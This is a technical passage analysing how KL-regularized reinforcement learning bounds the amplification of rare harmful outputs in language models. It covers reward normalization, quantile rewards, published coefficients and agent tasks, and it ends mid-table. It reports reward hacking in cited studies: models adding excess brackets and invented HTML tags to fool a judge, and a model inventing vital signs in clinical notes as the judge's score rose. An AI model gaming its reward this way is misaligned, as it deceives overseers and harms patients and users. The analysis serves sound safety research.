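*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group's standard deviation with that of the whole training batch, which typically contains a thousand or more responses to many different prompts. How this affects the optimum depends on where the KL penalty enters the calculation.

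The basic version subtracts the penalty from the reward and then standardizes the result. This scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the optimum is still the tilt of the raw reward at the original β, and normalization only changes the size of the training steps. A variant for harder tasks subtracts each group's mean reward, divides by the batch standard deviation and adds the KL penalty separately, using an estimator with the correct gradient. The effective coefficient is then β times the batch standard deviation, so it is the same for every prompt but drifts as that standard deviation changes. If the batch standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is 0.4, the gap in normalized reward between a success and a failure is 2.5 on every problem, whereas large-group GRPO would make it about 10 on a problem with a 1% success rate.

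Neither version bounds an unbounded reward. Even the ceiling on a single normalized score rises, to 32 in a batch of 1,024.

Hu and colleagues argue that normalizing within a group is unstable because the standard deviation approaches zero when rewards are similar, "causing the advantage to explode". The normalized score itself cannot explode, since it never exceeds (G − 1)/√G for a group of size G, but the factor that magnifies small reward differences grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Ge and Liang (2026) defend per-prompt normalization in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, where they interpret dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt.

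### Normalizing after a sigmoid

The magnification can cancel the effect of a squashing function. Suppose that seven responses in a group of eight score 5 above the reference reward, and the reward model overrates the eighth at 50 above it. The centred sigmoid gives the seven a reward of 0.9933 and the eighth 1.0000. At β = 0.1, that gap of 0.0067 would multiply the odds of the overrated response against any of the others by only 1.07.

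But the group's standard deviation is only 0.0024. Dividing by it stretches the gap 423-fold, to 2.83, which has the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.00024. An exact tilt with those constants would multiply the odds by about 2 × 10^12. The range is still finite, but normalization has undone the sigmoid's flattening, which was supposed to make a score of 50 nearly equivalent to a score of 5.

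Clipping is safer in this example. A ceiling at 5 above the reference makes all eight responses tie, so each gets a normalized score of zero. But if one of them scored 4.99, just below the ceiling, its normalized score would be −2.47.

Adding a constant to the standard deviation limits how much dividing by it can magnify reward differences. With a constant of 0.1, no difference can grow more than tenfold. The much smaller constants used only to prevent division by zero give little protection. Subtracting the group mean without dividing avoids the magnification. Standardizing before the sigmoid keeps the final reward between 0 and 1, but if the mean and standard deviation change with the trained policy, so do the sigmoid's center and scale.

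### Replacing scores with ranks

Rank normalization sets u(y) to the quantile of y's reward, meaning the probability that a random base response to the same prompt scores no higher than y:

u(y) = P(r(y′) ≤ r(y)), with y′ drawn from π0.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calls this the quantile reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same quantity, called the calibrated reward, but counts a tie as half a win. This quantity is close to the average Bradley–Terry probability of beating a random base response, except that the response with the higher score always wins.

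The size of a score no longer matters. Balashankar and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of r leaves the quantiles unchanged. Raising rewards to the eighth power, which made training collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, would therefore have no effect here, and neither would shifting them by an arbitrary amount for each prompt.

If scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the quantiles of base responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A tenth of them lie above 0.9, a hundredth above 0.99, and so on. This makes the normalizer a simple integral:

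Z = ∫ exp(t/β) dt from 0 to 1 = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

No response has a quantile above 1, so the largest density ratio is

exp(1/β)/Z = 1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))),

which is very close to 1/β once β is 0.2 or less. A harm with base rate p therefore stays below about p/β, even if the reward model ranks it above everything else. At β = 0.01, a one-in-a-million harm can become at most a one-in-10,000 harm.

| β | Range bound, exp(1/β) | Largest ratio with the quantile reward |
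|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10^10 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | 100 |

The range bound is so much larger because it covers the case where almost every base response has the lowest reward. With uniform quantiles, a fraction β of base responses always have rewards within β of the maximum. Each of these has at least 1/e (about 37%) of the maximum weight, which limits how much probability an overrated response can gain.

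With the "no higher than" definition, the cap still holds when responses tie, because ties only raise quantiles, which makes Z larger. Counting ties as half can break the cap. In the three-response example where C scores 50, the first definition gives A, B and C quantiles of 0.7, 0.999 and 1. At β = 0.1, C ends up with 0.3% of the probability, three times its base share. Counting ties as half gives quantiles of 0.35, 0.85 and 0.9995, and C ends up with 1.5%, which is 14.5 times its base share and above the cap of 10.

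With pass/fail rewards, the choice of definition matters even more. Suppose the base policy passes once in 10,000 attempts. Under the first definition, a failure gets a reward of 0.9999 and a success gets 1, so training at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of success by only 1.01. Under the half-tie definition, the two rewards differ by 0.5, so the same training multiplies the odds by exp(50).

#### Best-of-n sampling

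The simplest way to exploit a reward model is to draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest score. A response can be selected only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The density ratio of best-of-n sampling to the base policy therefore never exceeds n, however wrong the reward model is. For continuous scores, Balashankar and colleagues give the exact ratio as n·u(y)^(n − 1), where u(y) is the quantile of y's score under the base policy.

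The exponential tilt reproduces this distribution if training uses log u as the reward instead of u. Then exp(log(u)/β) is u^(1/β), Z is β/(β + 1), and the density ratio is (1 + 1/β)·u^(1/β). This is the density ratio of best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/β, or best-of-101 at β = 0.01. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the tilt of the plain quantile reward as an approximation to the same policy.

If developers then apply best-of-n to the trained model, this multiplies the cap on the ratio by n. For example, best-of-4 raises a cap of 100 to 400.

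#### Transforming the quantile again

Another increasing function f can also be applied to the quantile. For small β, the largest density ratio is then approximately f′(1)/β, if the slope f′(1) is finite and positive. Squaring the quantile doubles this cap, and taking the square root halves it. A function that restores a normal distribution of rewards has an infinite slope at 1 and removes the cap, much as the logit did in Llama 2.

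Balashankar and colleagues choose f to suit how people will sample from the finished model. For best-of-4 sampling they recommend exp(10u), whose slope at the top is about 220,000, so the cap is 220,000 times looser than the plain quantile's unless β rises in proportion. For attackers who sample repeatedly and keep the worst response, they recommend −exp(−10u). This function is steep among the responses that the reward model ranks lowest and almost flat among the rest, so training with it mainly suppresses the lowest-ranked responses and barely favours the best over the merely good. At β = 0.01, its exact tilt makes no response more than 2.1 times as likely.

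#### Estimating quantiles from samples

With quantile rewards, developers don't need to estimate Z, but they do have to estimate quantiles by sampling base responses, so the error is in u instead. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if raw rewards have a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate of Z at β = 0.1 would take about 10^40 samples, because extremely rare high scores dominate the average.

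Balashankar and colleagues apply a standard inequality to bound the error in their quantile estimates. With K reference responses per prompt, the error in every quantile is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) with probability 1 − δ. Their experiments use K = 100, which gives a bound of 0.136 at 95% confidence. An error of that size changes a response's weight by a factor of about 4 at β = 0.1, and by a factor of about 800,000 at β = 0.01, near the bottom of the range they tried. Guaranteeing an error no larger than β at the same confidence would take 184 reference responses per prompt at β = 0.1 and 18,400 at β = 0.01.

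The cap on amplification is less sensitive to these errors. All responses that beat every reference sample tie at an estimated quantile of 1. If they make up a fraction f of the base policy's output, no response can become more than 1/f times as likely, just as with a clipping ceiling. With a single reference sample, f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so on one prompt in 100 it is below 1% and the cap is above 100. Averaged over prompts, the rate of a harm with base rate p still stays below p·(1 + log(1/p)), which is 0.000015 for a one-in-a-million harm. With K samples, this limit is at most K times as large. The main drawback of using few samples is that many responses tie, so the reward distinguishes less finely between them.

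Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Their method, QRPO, fits the policy directly. For each training response, a squared loss pulls the log density ratio towards u/β − log Z, so the target density ratio never exceeds about 1/β. But the loss, like IPO's, applies only to responses in the training data. At β = 0.01, it raises the probability of training responses above the 95th percentile and lowers the probability of the rest. Which other responses gain the probability removed from these depends on how the model generalizes.

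Quantiles also become less informative as the policy improves, because nearly all its responses eventually rank close to 1 against the base policy. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training. If the quantiles stay those of the original base policy, three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.033, with a cap of 30. If developers recompute the quantiles against each new reference policy, the caps multiply to 1,000 after three rounds.

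## Is the bound small enough to matter at the settings people use?

The harm limit p·exp(Δ/β) is useful only if β is large enough. Let δ be the highest harm rate that developers will accept. The limit stays at or below δ exactly when

β ≥ Δ/log(δ/p).

If p is 10^(−6) and δ is 10^(−3), training can multiply the harm rate by at most 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.9, without exceeding δ. To guarantee this, a reward between 0 and 1 needs a β of at least 0.145, and a reward clipped to the interval from −5 to 5 needs at least 1.45. If β is below Δ/log(1/p), which is 0.072 for the narrower reward and 0.72 for the wider one, the limit on the harm rate exceeds 1, so even a model that always gives harmful responses would satisfy it.

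The required β falls only slowly as the base harm rate falls. Even at a base rate of 10^(−12), a reward between 0 and 1 needs a β of 0.048 to keep the harm rate to one in 1,000. That target is lenient. If users send a million such prompts a day, a base rate of 10^(−6) means about one harmful response a day, while the target allows a thousand. Keeping the number to ten a day would take a β of 0.43.

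### Coefficients in published recipes

Published KL coefficients (β) are mostly far smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a typical range of 0.01 to 0.2 for RLHF, with a default of 0.05. For a reward between 0 and 1, the factor exp(Δ/β) is 148 at 0.2, 485 million at 0.05 and 3 × 10^43 at 0.01, so only the top of that range meets the requirement. Training on automatically checked answers often uses even smaller values. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' reference, recommends at least 0.001 and warns that lower values let the model drift from the reference policy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) includes a "strong stress test" at β = 1, which it describes as far above common values such as 0.04.

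Several recipes give enough detail to calculate a factor:

- *Tulu 3* (2024) trained models on mathematics and checkable instructions. A correct answer earned 10, a wrong one 0, and an unfinished response incurred a penalty of 10.
- *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) trained a router for an AI agent's memory, with 1 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and some smaller penalties.
- *ToolPRMBench* (2026) and *ReCo* (2026) used rewards of 0 or 1.
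- *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes adding an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. The table assumes that each is 0 or 1.
- Fu and colleagues used a default coefficient of 0.005 in their main comparison, which included the centred sigmoid.

The last column gives the β that would keep a one-in-a-million harm below one in 1,000.

| Recipe | Reward range | β used | exp(Δ/β) | β needed |
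|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 70 billion parameters | −10 to 10 | 0.7 | 3 × 10^12 | 2.9 |
| *Tulu 3*, 8 billion parameters | −10 to 10 | 0.15 (highest tried) | 8 × 10^57 | 2.9 |
| *From Lossy to Verified* | −1.5 to 1, before smaller penalties | 0.02 | 2 × 10^54 | 0.36 |
| *ToolPRMBench* | 0 or 1 | 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | 0.145 |
| Fu and colleagues, centred sigmoid | 0 to 1, before a length penalty | 0.005 | 7 × 10^86 | 0.145 |
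| *ReCo* | 0 or 1 | 0.001 | 2 × 10^434 | 0.145 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0 to 2 | 0.001 | 4 × 10^868 | 0.29 |

For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, every factor in the table gives a bound above 1, which rules nothing out. Even the smallest factor guarantees a harm rate below one in 1,000 only if the base rate is under 4 × 10^(−16). A single long text can easily be that improbable, but the base rate is the combined probability of all texts that do the harm.

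The coefficient of 0.7 is less strict than it looks because a correct answer earns a reward of 10. Dividing both by ten gives an equivalent setting, with a reward of 1 and β = 0.07. DeepSeek's factor understates how far its model could move from the original, because the R1-Zero run replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the limit relative to the original model is the product of 26 such factors, about 10^22,583.

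All the recipes in the table except those of *Tulu 3* and Fu and colleagues use GRPO, which does not train toward the exponential tilt because it rescales the rewards and its penalty acts like the reverse divergence. For the GRPO recipes, the factor is the one an exact tilt of the same reward would have at the same β.

Developers have some reason to choose small KL coefficients. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0.04. The smaller value scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three kinds of task and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. At 0.04, responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps. This comparison used a single training set, and the differences are small.

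With learned reward models, the evidence favours a stronger penalty. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 with untransformed rewards, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. But a β of 0.1 would still be below the 0.145 needed even with a reward between 0 and 1.

### How much ordinary high-scoring responses help

If a known share of base responses score near the ceiling, the one-sided inequality gives a much smaller factor than the range bound. The next table shows the smallest β that keeps a one-in-a-million harm below one in 1,000 for the transformations in the earlier sections.

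| Transformed reward | Smallest sufficient β |
|---|---|
| Any reward between −5 and 5 | 1.45 |
| Any reward between 0 and 1 | 0.145 |
| Log-sigmoid, median reference | 0.11 |
| Probability of beating a random base response | 0.072 |
| Rank among base responses | 0.001 |
| Reward clipped at the base policy's 99th percentile | Any positive value |

Some published settings meet the target. Balashankar and colleagues tried ranks with coefficients down to roughly 0.01, where the factor is 100. For the log-sigmoid with a reference at the 85th percentile, the factor just meets the target at Wang and colleagues' largest coefficient, 0.140, where it is about 940. At their smallest coefficient, 0.020, it is 7 × 10^15.

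With pass/fail rewards, the limit is p/q, where q is the base policy's pass rate on the problem. The requirement becomes q ≥ p/δ, which is q ≥ 0.1% in this example. Before its final stage of training, the larger model in *Tulu 3* solved 93.5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On a problem with that pass rate, the exact tilt can make a response at most 1.07 times as likely, while the range bound allows a factor of 3 × 10^12. Problems with pass rates below 0.1% don't meet the requirement at any β small enough to matter in practice.

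If base scores have a standard normal distribution and the reference is at the median, the best choice of threshold lowers the factor for the centred sigmoid at β = 0.005 from 7 × 10^86 to about 1.1 million. This is still slightly too large for the bound to rule out a one-in-a-million harm becoming certain.

A chi-squared penalty would make small coefficients more useful, because it lowers the factor to about 1 + Δ/β. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a penalty of this type and clips the reward. For a range of Δ = 1 and β = 0.01, the factor is about 101, though the same coefficient can allow different amounts of optimization under the two penalties.

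### Computing a factor from samples

Developers don't have to assume a distribution for the base policy's scores. They can compute a factor for a prompt from a known reward ceiling c and a sample of responses:

1. List a few thresholds t before looking at the data.
2. Sample responses from the base policy and compute their transformed rewards.
3. For each t, count the responses with rewards of at least t and calculate a lower confidence limit L on their true share, for example with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities.
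4. Calculate exp((c − t)/β)/L for each t and keep the smallest result.

Choosing the best of several thresholds makes the result more likely to look good by chance. With five thresholds, a 99% confidence limit for each gives at least 95% confidence that all five hold. Developers can also choose the threshold t using one sample and estimate the share using another.

Suppose the reward is a centred sigmoid, so c = 1, and β = 0.1. A sample of 1,000 base responses might give these results.

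| Threshold t | Responses at or above t | 99% lower limit on their share | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 503 | 46.6% | 319 |
| 0.65 | 268 | 23.6% | 140 |
| 0.75 | 136 | 11.2% | 109 |
| 0.85 | 41 | 2.8% | 162 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.015% | 11,100 |

The smallest bound on amplification is a factor of 109, compared with 22,026 from the reward range alone. A lower threshold makes the exponential large, and a higher one leaves too few responses above it to estimate their share. With the factor of 109, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance before training would stay below about one in 9,000 afterward.

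The same sample can give a tighter bound without a threshold. The largest possible density ratio is exp(c/β)/Z, and its inverse is the average of exp((u − c)/β) over base responses. Each term is between 0 and 1, so we can accept each response with probability equal to its term. The number accepted then follows a binomial distribution. For standard normal scores, we would accept about 38 of the 1,000 responses. The 95% lower limit on the acceptance rate is then 2.9%, which bounds the density ratio at 35. The true maximum is about 26.

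Each calculation covers one prompt. At 95% confidence per prompt, up to about 500 of 10,000 factors could be wrong. Being 95% confident in all 10,000 requires a much higher confidence level for each, but with 38 acceptances this only raises the factor from 35 to about 60. Generating and scoring ten million responses takes the most computation.

### The base harm rate is harder to measure

A small factor guarantees little unless the base harm rate, p, is also small, and p must be estimated separately. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. The 1,000 responses in the example could therefore show only that p is below about 0.3%. Multiplying by 35 gives a limit of about 10% on harm after training. Keeping that limit below one in 1,000 would take about 105,000 responses to the same prompt, all harmless. Showing that p is below one in a million would take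 about three million harmless responses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate harm rates from fewer samples. They make harmful responses more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's, so a response that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of a harmful one. The average weight over all sampled responses, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates the original model's harm rate. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates around 10^(−4) from 500 samples.

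The brute-force comparison used 10,000 samples per prompt, so it cannot directly check estimates far below 10^(−4). The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It can miss a type of harm that the unsafe version seldom produces, and the estimate will then usually be too low, so an estimate of zero is not an upper limit on p.

Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that p is tiny. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A model that has not yet had safety training would probably do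 worse.

Small changes in wording can change p by orders of magnitude. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated a harm rate of 1.3 × 10^(−7) for Llama-3.1-8B. When they had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to break the safeguards, one version had an estimated harm rate of 28%. A factor of 100 would keep the harm rate on the original question below about one in 77,000, but the odds form of the bound would allow a rate of up to 97% on that reworded version.

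### One bad prompt in a good average

Averaging over prompts can hide this kind of exception. Suppose the base harm rate is 10^(−9) on 9,999 of a test set's 10,000 prompts and 1% on the last, so the average is about one in a million. If training can multiply the odds of harm by at most 100 on every prompt, the average harm rate stays below one in 10,000. But the odds on the last prompt can rise from 1:99 to about 1:1, so anyone who finds that prompt and uses it repeatedly can get harmful output about half the time.

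The factor also varies between prompts, and it may be largest where p is largest. Multiplying the average factor by the average harm rate can therefore give a number far below the true average limit, so developers have to multiply the two for each prompt before averaging.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish the highest harm probability among a set of queries from the chance that at least one query produces harm when each gets a single response. They find that much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, which a small evaluation may not include. To extrapolate to larger numbers of queries, they transform each query's probability p to −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend that line.

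In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and below it 34% of the time. A forecast that is ten times too low makes the harm limit ten times too low. The method also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker has good reason to send ones that don't.

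### What a vacuous factor implies

A vacuous factor describes the worst reward model and the exact optimum, and real training may stop long before that point, so the factor is not evidence that a model is dangerous. In *Tulu 3*, the larger model had a factor of 3 × 10^12, but its measured KL divergence stayed "well below 1" throughout the run. Its average score on six safety tests fell only from 89.0 to 88.3. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes 150 training steps with no KL penalty, so no finite factor applies, yet the measured divergence stayed below 0.3.

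These measurements are reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that rare harms stay rare. Even if 0.3 is the divergence for whole responses rather than a per-token average, a policy within 0.3 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 3.2%. The guide's recommended target of 5 to 8 nats would allow a rise to between 41% and 63%. Safety tests with a few thousand prompts can't detect a harm that rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

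Even a modest realized amplification factor can do damage when the harm is not very rare in the base model. In the clinical-note experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues, 1.6% of the base model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. They trained the model with DPO against a judge they had corrected using eight labelled notes from the base model. After 128 updates, the share had risen to 19.8%, about 12 times the base model's rate. The judge's score for completeness rose, while a stronger model's rating of the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

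Small drift in one run is also weak evidence that the next will drift little. *Tulu 3* attributes its low divergence mainly to a low learning rate. In early experiments with a higher rate, the divergence could "explode" and average scores dropped. The learning rate does not appear in exp(Δ/β), so a developer who raises it to speed up training can increase the divergence without changing the calculated bound.

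## Does the guarantee hold for trained models and multi-step tasks?

The harm bound applies to the exponential tilt π*, the exact optimum of the training objective. Real training stops at some other policy, and even a nearly optimal one can produce a rare harm far more often than π* does. Many current training recipes also drop or weaken the KL penalty, so their optimum is no longer a tilt of the original base policy. When an agent's tools respond unpredictably, a bounded reward doesn't cap the density ratio even at the exact optimum.

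### Close to the optimum is not close enough

The objective can be written as J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). At π = π* the last term is zero, so J(π*) = β·log Z. Subtracting gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

A policy whose objective value is ε below the best possible therefore has a KL divergence of exactly ε/β from the tilt.

Suppose that a bounded reward keeps the tilt's harm rate at one in 10,000. With β = 0.1, training ends with a gap of 0.1, a tenth of the range of a reward between 0 and 1. The trained policy is then 1 nat from the tilt. Sorting responses into harmful and harmless, as before, gives a condition on its harm rate q:

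1 ≥ q·log(q/0.0001) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/0.9999).

This allows q to be as high as 15.5%, so a small optimization gap leaves only the weak kind of limit that a KL budget gives.

| Gap ε at β = 0.1 | KL from the tilt | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.38% |
| 0.00014 | 0.0014 | 0.1% |

Even in the last row, the harm rate can be ten times the tilt's. With a smaller β, the same gap allows more harm. At β = 0.01, a policy that always gives harmful responses is only 0.092 below the optimum.

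Developers could try to measure the gap by estimating β·log Z, which depends only on the base policy's responses. But with a centred sigmoid, a median reference, normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, getting the standard error down to 0.00014 takes about two million base responses to one prompt.

A harm rate of 15.5% is the worst case, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to reach it. The identity shows only that a high objective value can't rule it out.

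#### Do trained models reach the tilt?

Dandapanthula and colleagues call it a "simplifying assumption" that post-training produces an exponential tilt. PPO only approximates the exact optimum from samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that nobody finds this optimum by enumerating a large language model's responses.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) give finite model capacity and imperfect optimization as reasons why a trained policy might miss its tilt. They used GRPO to train 20 copies of a small Qwen model, each on a different reward that a program could compute, such as vocabulary diversity or readability. They compared how much training had changed each copy's log-probabilities for various responses. The changes varied along about half as many directions as the rewards did. With exact tilts, the numbers of directions would have matched, because each change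 would have equaled the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which responses become more likely, and a harmful response might gain probability because it resembles a rewarded one.

Hamidieh and colleagues treat β·log(π/π0) as a trained policy's implicit reward, meaning the reward for which that policy would be exactly optimal. The harm bound always holds when it uses the range of this implicit reward. But this bound doesn't help developers in advance, because the range depends on the density ratios they want to limit.

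### Training without a KL penalty

With β = 0, the objective "makes no reference to the base model", as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, so no bound on the density ratio applies. How far the model drifts depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and what training reinforces.

Several recent recipes for training reasoning, coding and agent models omit the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large coding and agent model, removed the KL term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement" and has none in its agent objective. The β of 2 in the report is a cutoff for mismatches between the training software and the sampling software. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model together exceeded the memory of two GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026) set the coefficient to 0 when training a model to reason with tools,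 and *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disabled the penalty so that only the reward would shape the policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in domains such as mathematics. When it does use a penalty, it corrects the biased KL gradient that contributes to GRPO's unusual stationary policies.

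Other developers have found reasons to keep the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) compared penalty coefficients of 0 and 0.005 for 7-billion-parameter agents that operate graphical interfaces. Without the penalty, the agents' choices became much less varied, which the paper interprets as premature collapse, and offline tests were worse at predicting success on live tasks. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty from GRPO made errors increase during training on tasks that give a reward only at the end.

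*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a KL penalty on the GSM8K math problems. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5, combined with a reward for correct formatting. The table shows test set accuracy.

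| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Removing the KL penalty did no damage when a program checked the answers. When the judge scored them, removing it left the larger model far worse than before training, even though the judge's scores were bounded. Ackermann and colleagues saw models produce excessive brackets and invented HTML tags to fool the judge. A bounded reward without a KL penalty therefore offers little protection when a model can fool the judge.

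Their own remedy, gradient regularization, penalizes steep changes in the average reward as the model's parameters change. Without any KL penalty, it raised the larger model's accuracy with the judge to 67.8%, a better result than the KL penalty gave. However, gradient regularization doesn't limit density ratios against the base policy.

#### PPO's ratio clip is not a substitute

Recipes without a KL penalty usually keep PPO's ratio clip. DeepTool describes the clip as preventing "excessive deviation from the reference policy", but the ratio in DeepTool's loss compares the model with its latest version. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), only the optional KL term compares the policy with the frozen initial model.

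The clip also applies to each token separately. GLM-5 sets the upper limit at 1.28 for its reasoning stage. If every token in a 100-token response became 1.28 times as likely, the whole response would become about 50 billion times as likely, without any token exceeding the limit.

### Resetting the reference policy

Other recipes keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because the KL term otherwise comes to dominate the loss and progress slows. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does it to keep updates gradual while training a model to give shorter answers. In Target Policy Optimization's experiments with models trained from scratch, the penalty measures drift only from the policy that produced the latest samples.

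As with quantile rewards, if each of i rounds reaches its optimal policy, the final policy is the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/i and the original reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result. After i rounds, the bound exp(Δ/β) becomes exp(iΔ/β). For a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, it grows from 7.4 after the first round to 22,026 after the fifth.

Clipping with a fixed ceiling is more robust to resets. Its limit is 1/q, where q is the share of the original base policy's responses at the ceiling. This limit doesn't depend on β, so resets don't weaken it as long as the ceiling doesn't change.

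The same experiments also give evidence that training doesn't necessarily reach the optimum. On a summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a stronger reward model. If training reached the optimum, lowering β without resets would have worked equally well, but none of the β values Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the resets. They attribute the difference to the long rounds of training between resets, which lead to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

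### Clipping the penalty itself

When trainers estimate the KL penalty from samples, a few extreme values of the log-ratio, log(π(y)/π0(y)), can destabilize training. A common remedy is to clip each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the resulting objective. Unlike the ordinary objective, it caps the penalty on a response at βτ, so once the log-ratio reaches τ, making the response still more likely doesn't raise the penalty per sample.

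For example, let β = 0.1 and τ = 5. Suppose a harmful response has a base probability of one in a billion and a transformed reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0.5. The ordinary tilt makes the harmful response 148 times as likely, so its probability remains below one in six million. The policy that maximizes the clipped objective gives the harmful response 63% of the time. The clipped penalty of 0.5 only cancels the response's reward advantage, and the policy also gains from making all the other responses less likely than under the base model. The result would still be 63% if the base probability were one in a trillion, because once clipped, the penalty doesn't depend on how rare the response was.

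A large enough τ avoids this. If τ is at least 1 more than the logarithm of the tilt's largest density ratio, the tilt is still optimal under the clipped penalty. A τ of at least 6 is enough in the example, and Δ/β + 1 is always enough for a reward with range Δ.

Tang and colleagues choose τ to estimate the objective accurately from a limited sample, rather than to bound harm. A lower τ reduces the noise but adds a mismatch of up to β times the average amount clipped, which more data doesn't remove. Their rule balances the two by clipping a smaller fraction of the log-ratios as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each and 95% confidence, it clips the most extreme 5.9%. This suits estimating an average, but a harm bound has to restrain the responses whose probability has risen the most.

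### Tasks with several steps

When a language model writes a response token by token, its choices alone determine the text, but an agent alternates between its own messages and results from outside, such as web pages, program output or a user's reply. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies how far the optimal policy can move from the base policy in such agent tasks. At each step, the model takes an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and incurs a KL penalty. The task then moves to a new state.

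If each action fully determines the next state, a trajectory of H steps behaves like one long response with a total reward between 0 and H. The optimal policy reweights trajectories exponentially by their total reward, making none more than exp(H/β) times as likely as under the reference model. If only the final result earns a reward, between 0 and 1, the limit is exp(1/β) for any number of steps.

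This argument fails when the outcomes are partly random. A tilt would make lucky trajectories more likely, including the luck itself, but training can't change how a website or a server behaves. It can only change the model's actions. The optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward, minus penalties, after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. V(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/β) over the base policy's actions. Multiplying these ratios along a trajectory and taking logarithms gives

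β · log(density ratio) = total reward + total bad luck − V(starting state).

The bad luck at a step is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed. It averages to zero at each step, but it can add up over an unlucky trajectory, and the density ratio grows with it.

#### An agent that keeps retrying

Liu uses a chain of states to show the effect. In a simplified version, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise, with β = 1. At each step, the base policy is equally likely to try or to quit. A try succeeds half the time and ends the task. After a failure, the agent chooses again. If it fails m times in a row, its attempts cause some harm, such as locking a user's account, and the task ends with no reward.

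Trying always has a higher value than quitting, so training raises the probability of trying to about 67% for most of a long chain. Each additional failed try then multiplies the trajectory's density ratio by about 1.34.

| Failures before the harm | Base probability of the harm | Density ratio at β = 1 | Density ratio as β approaches 0 |
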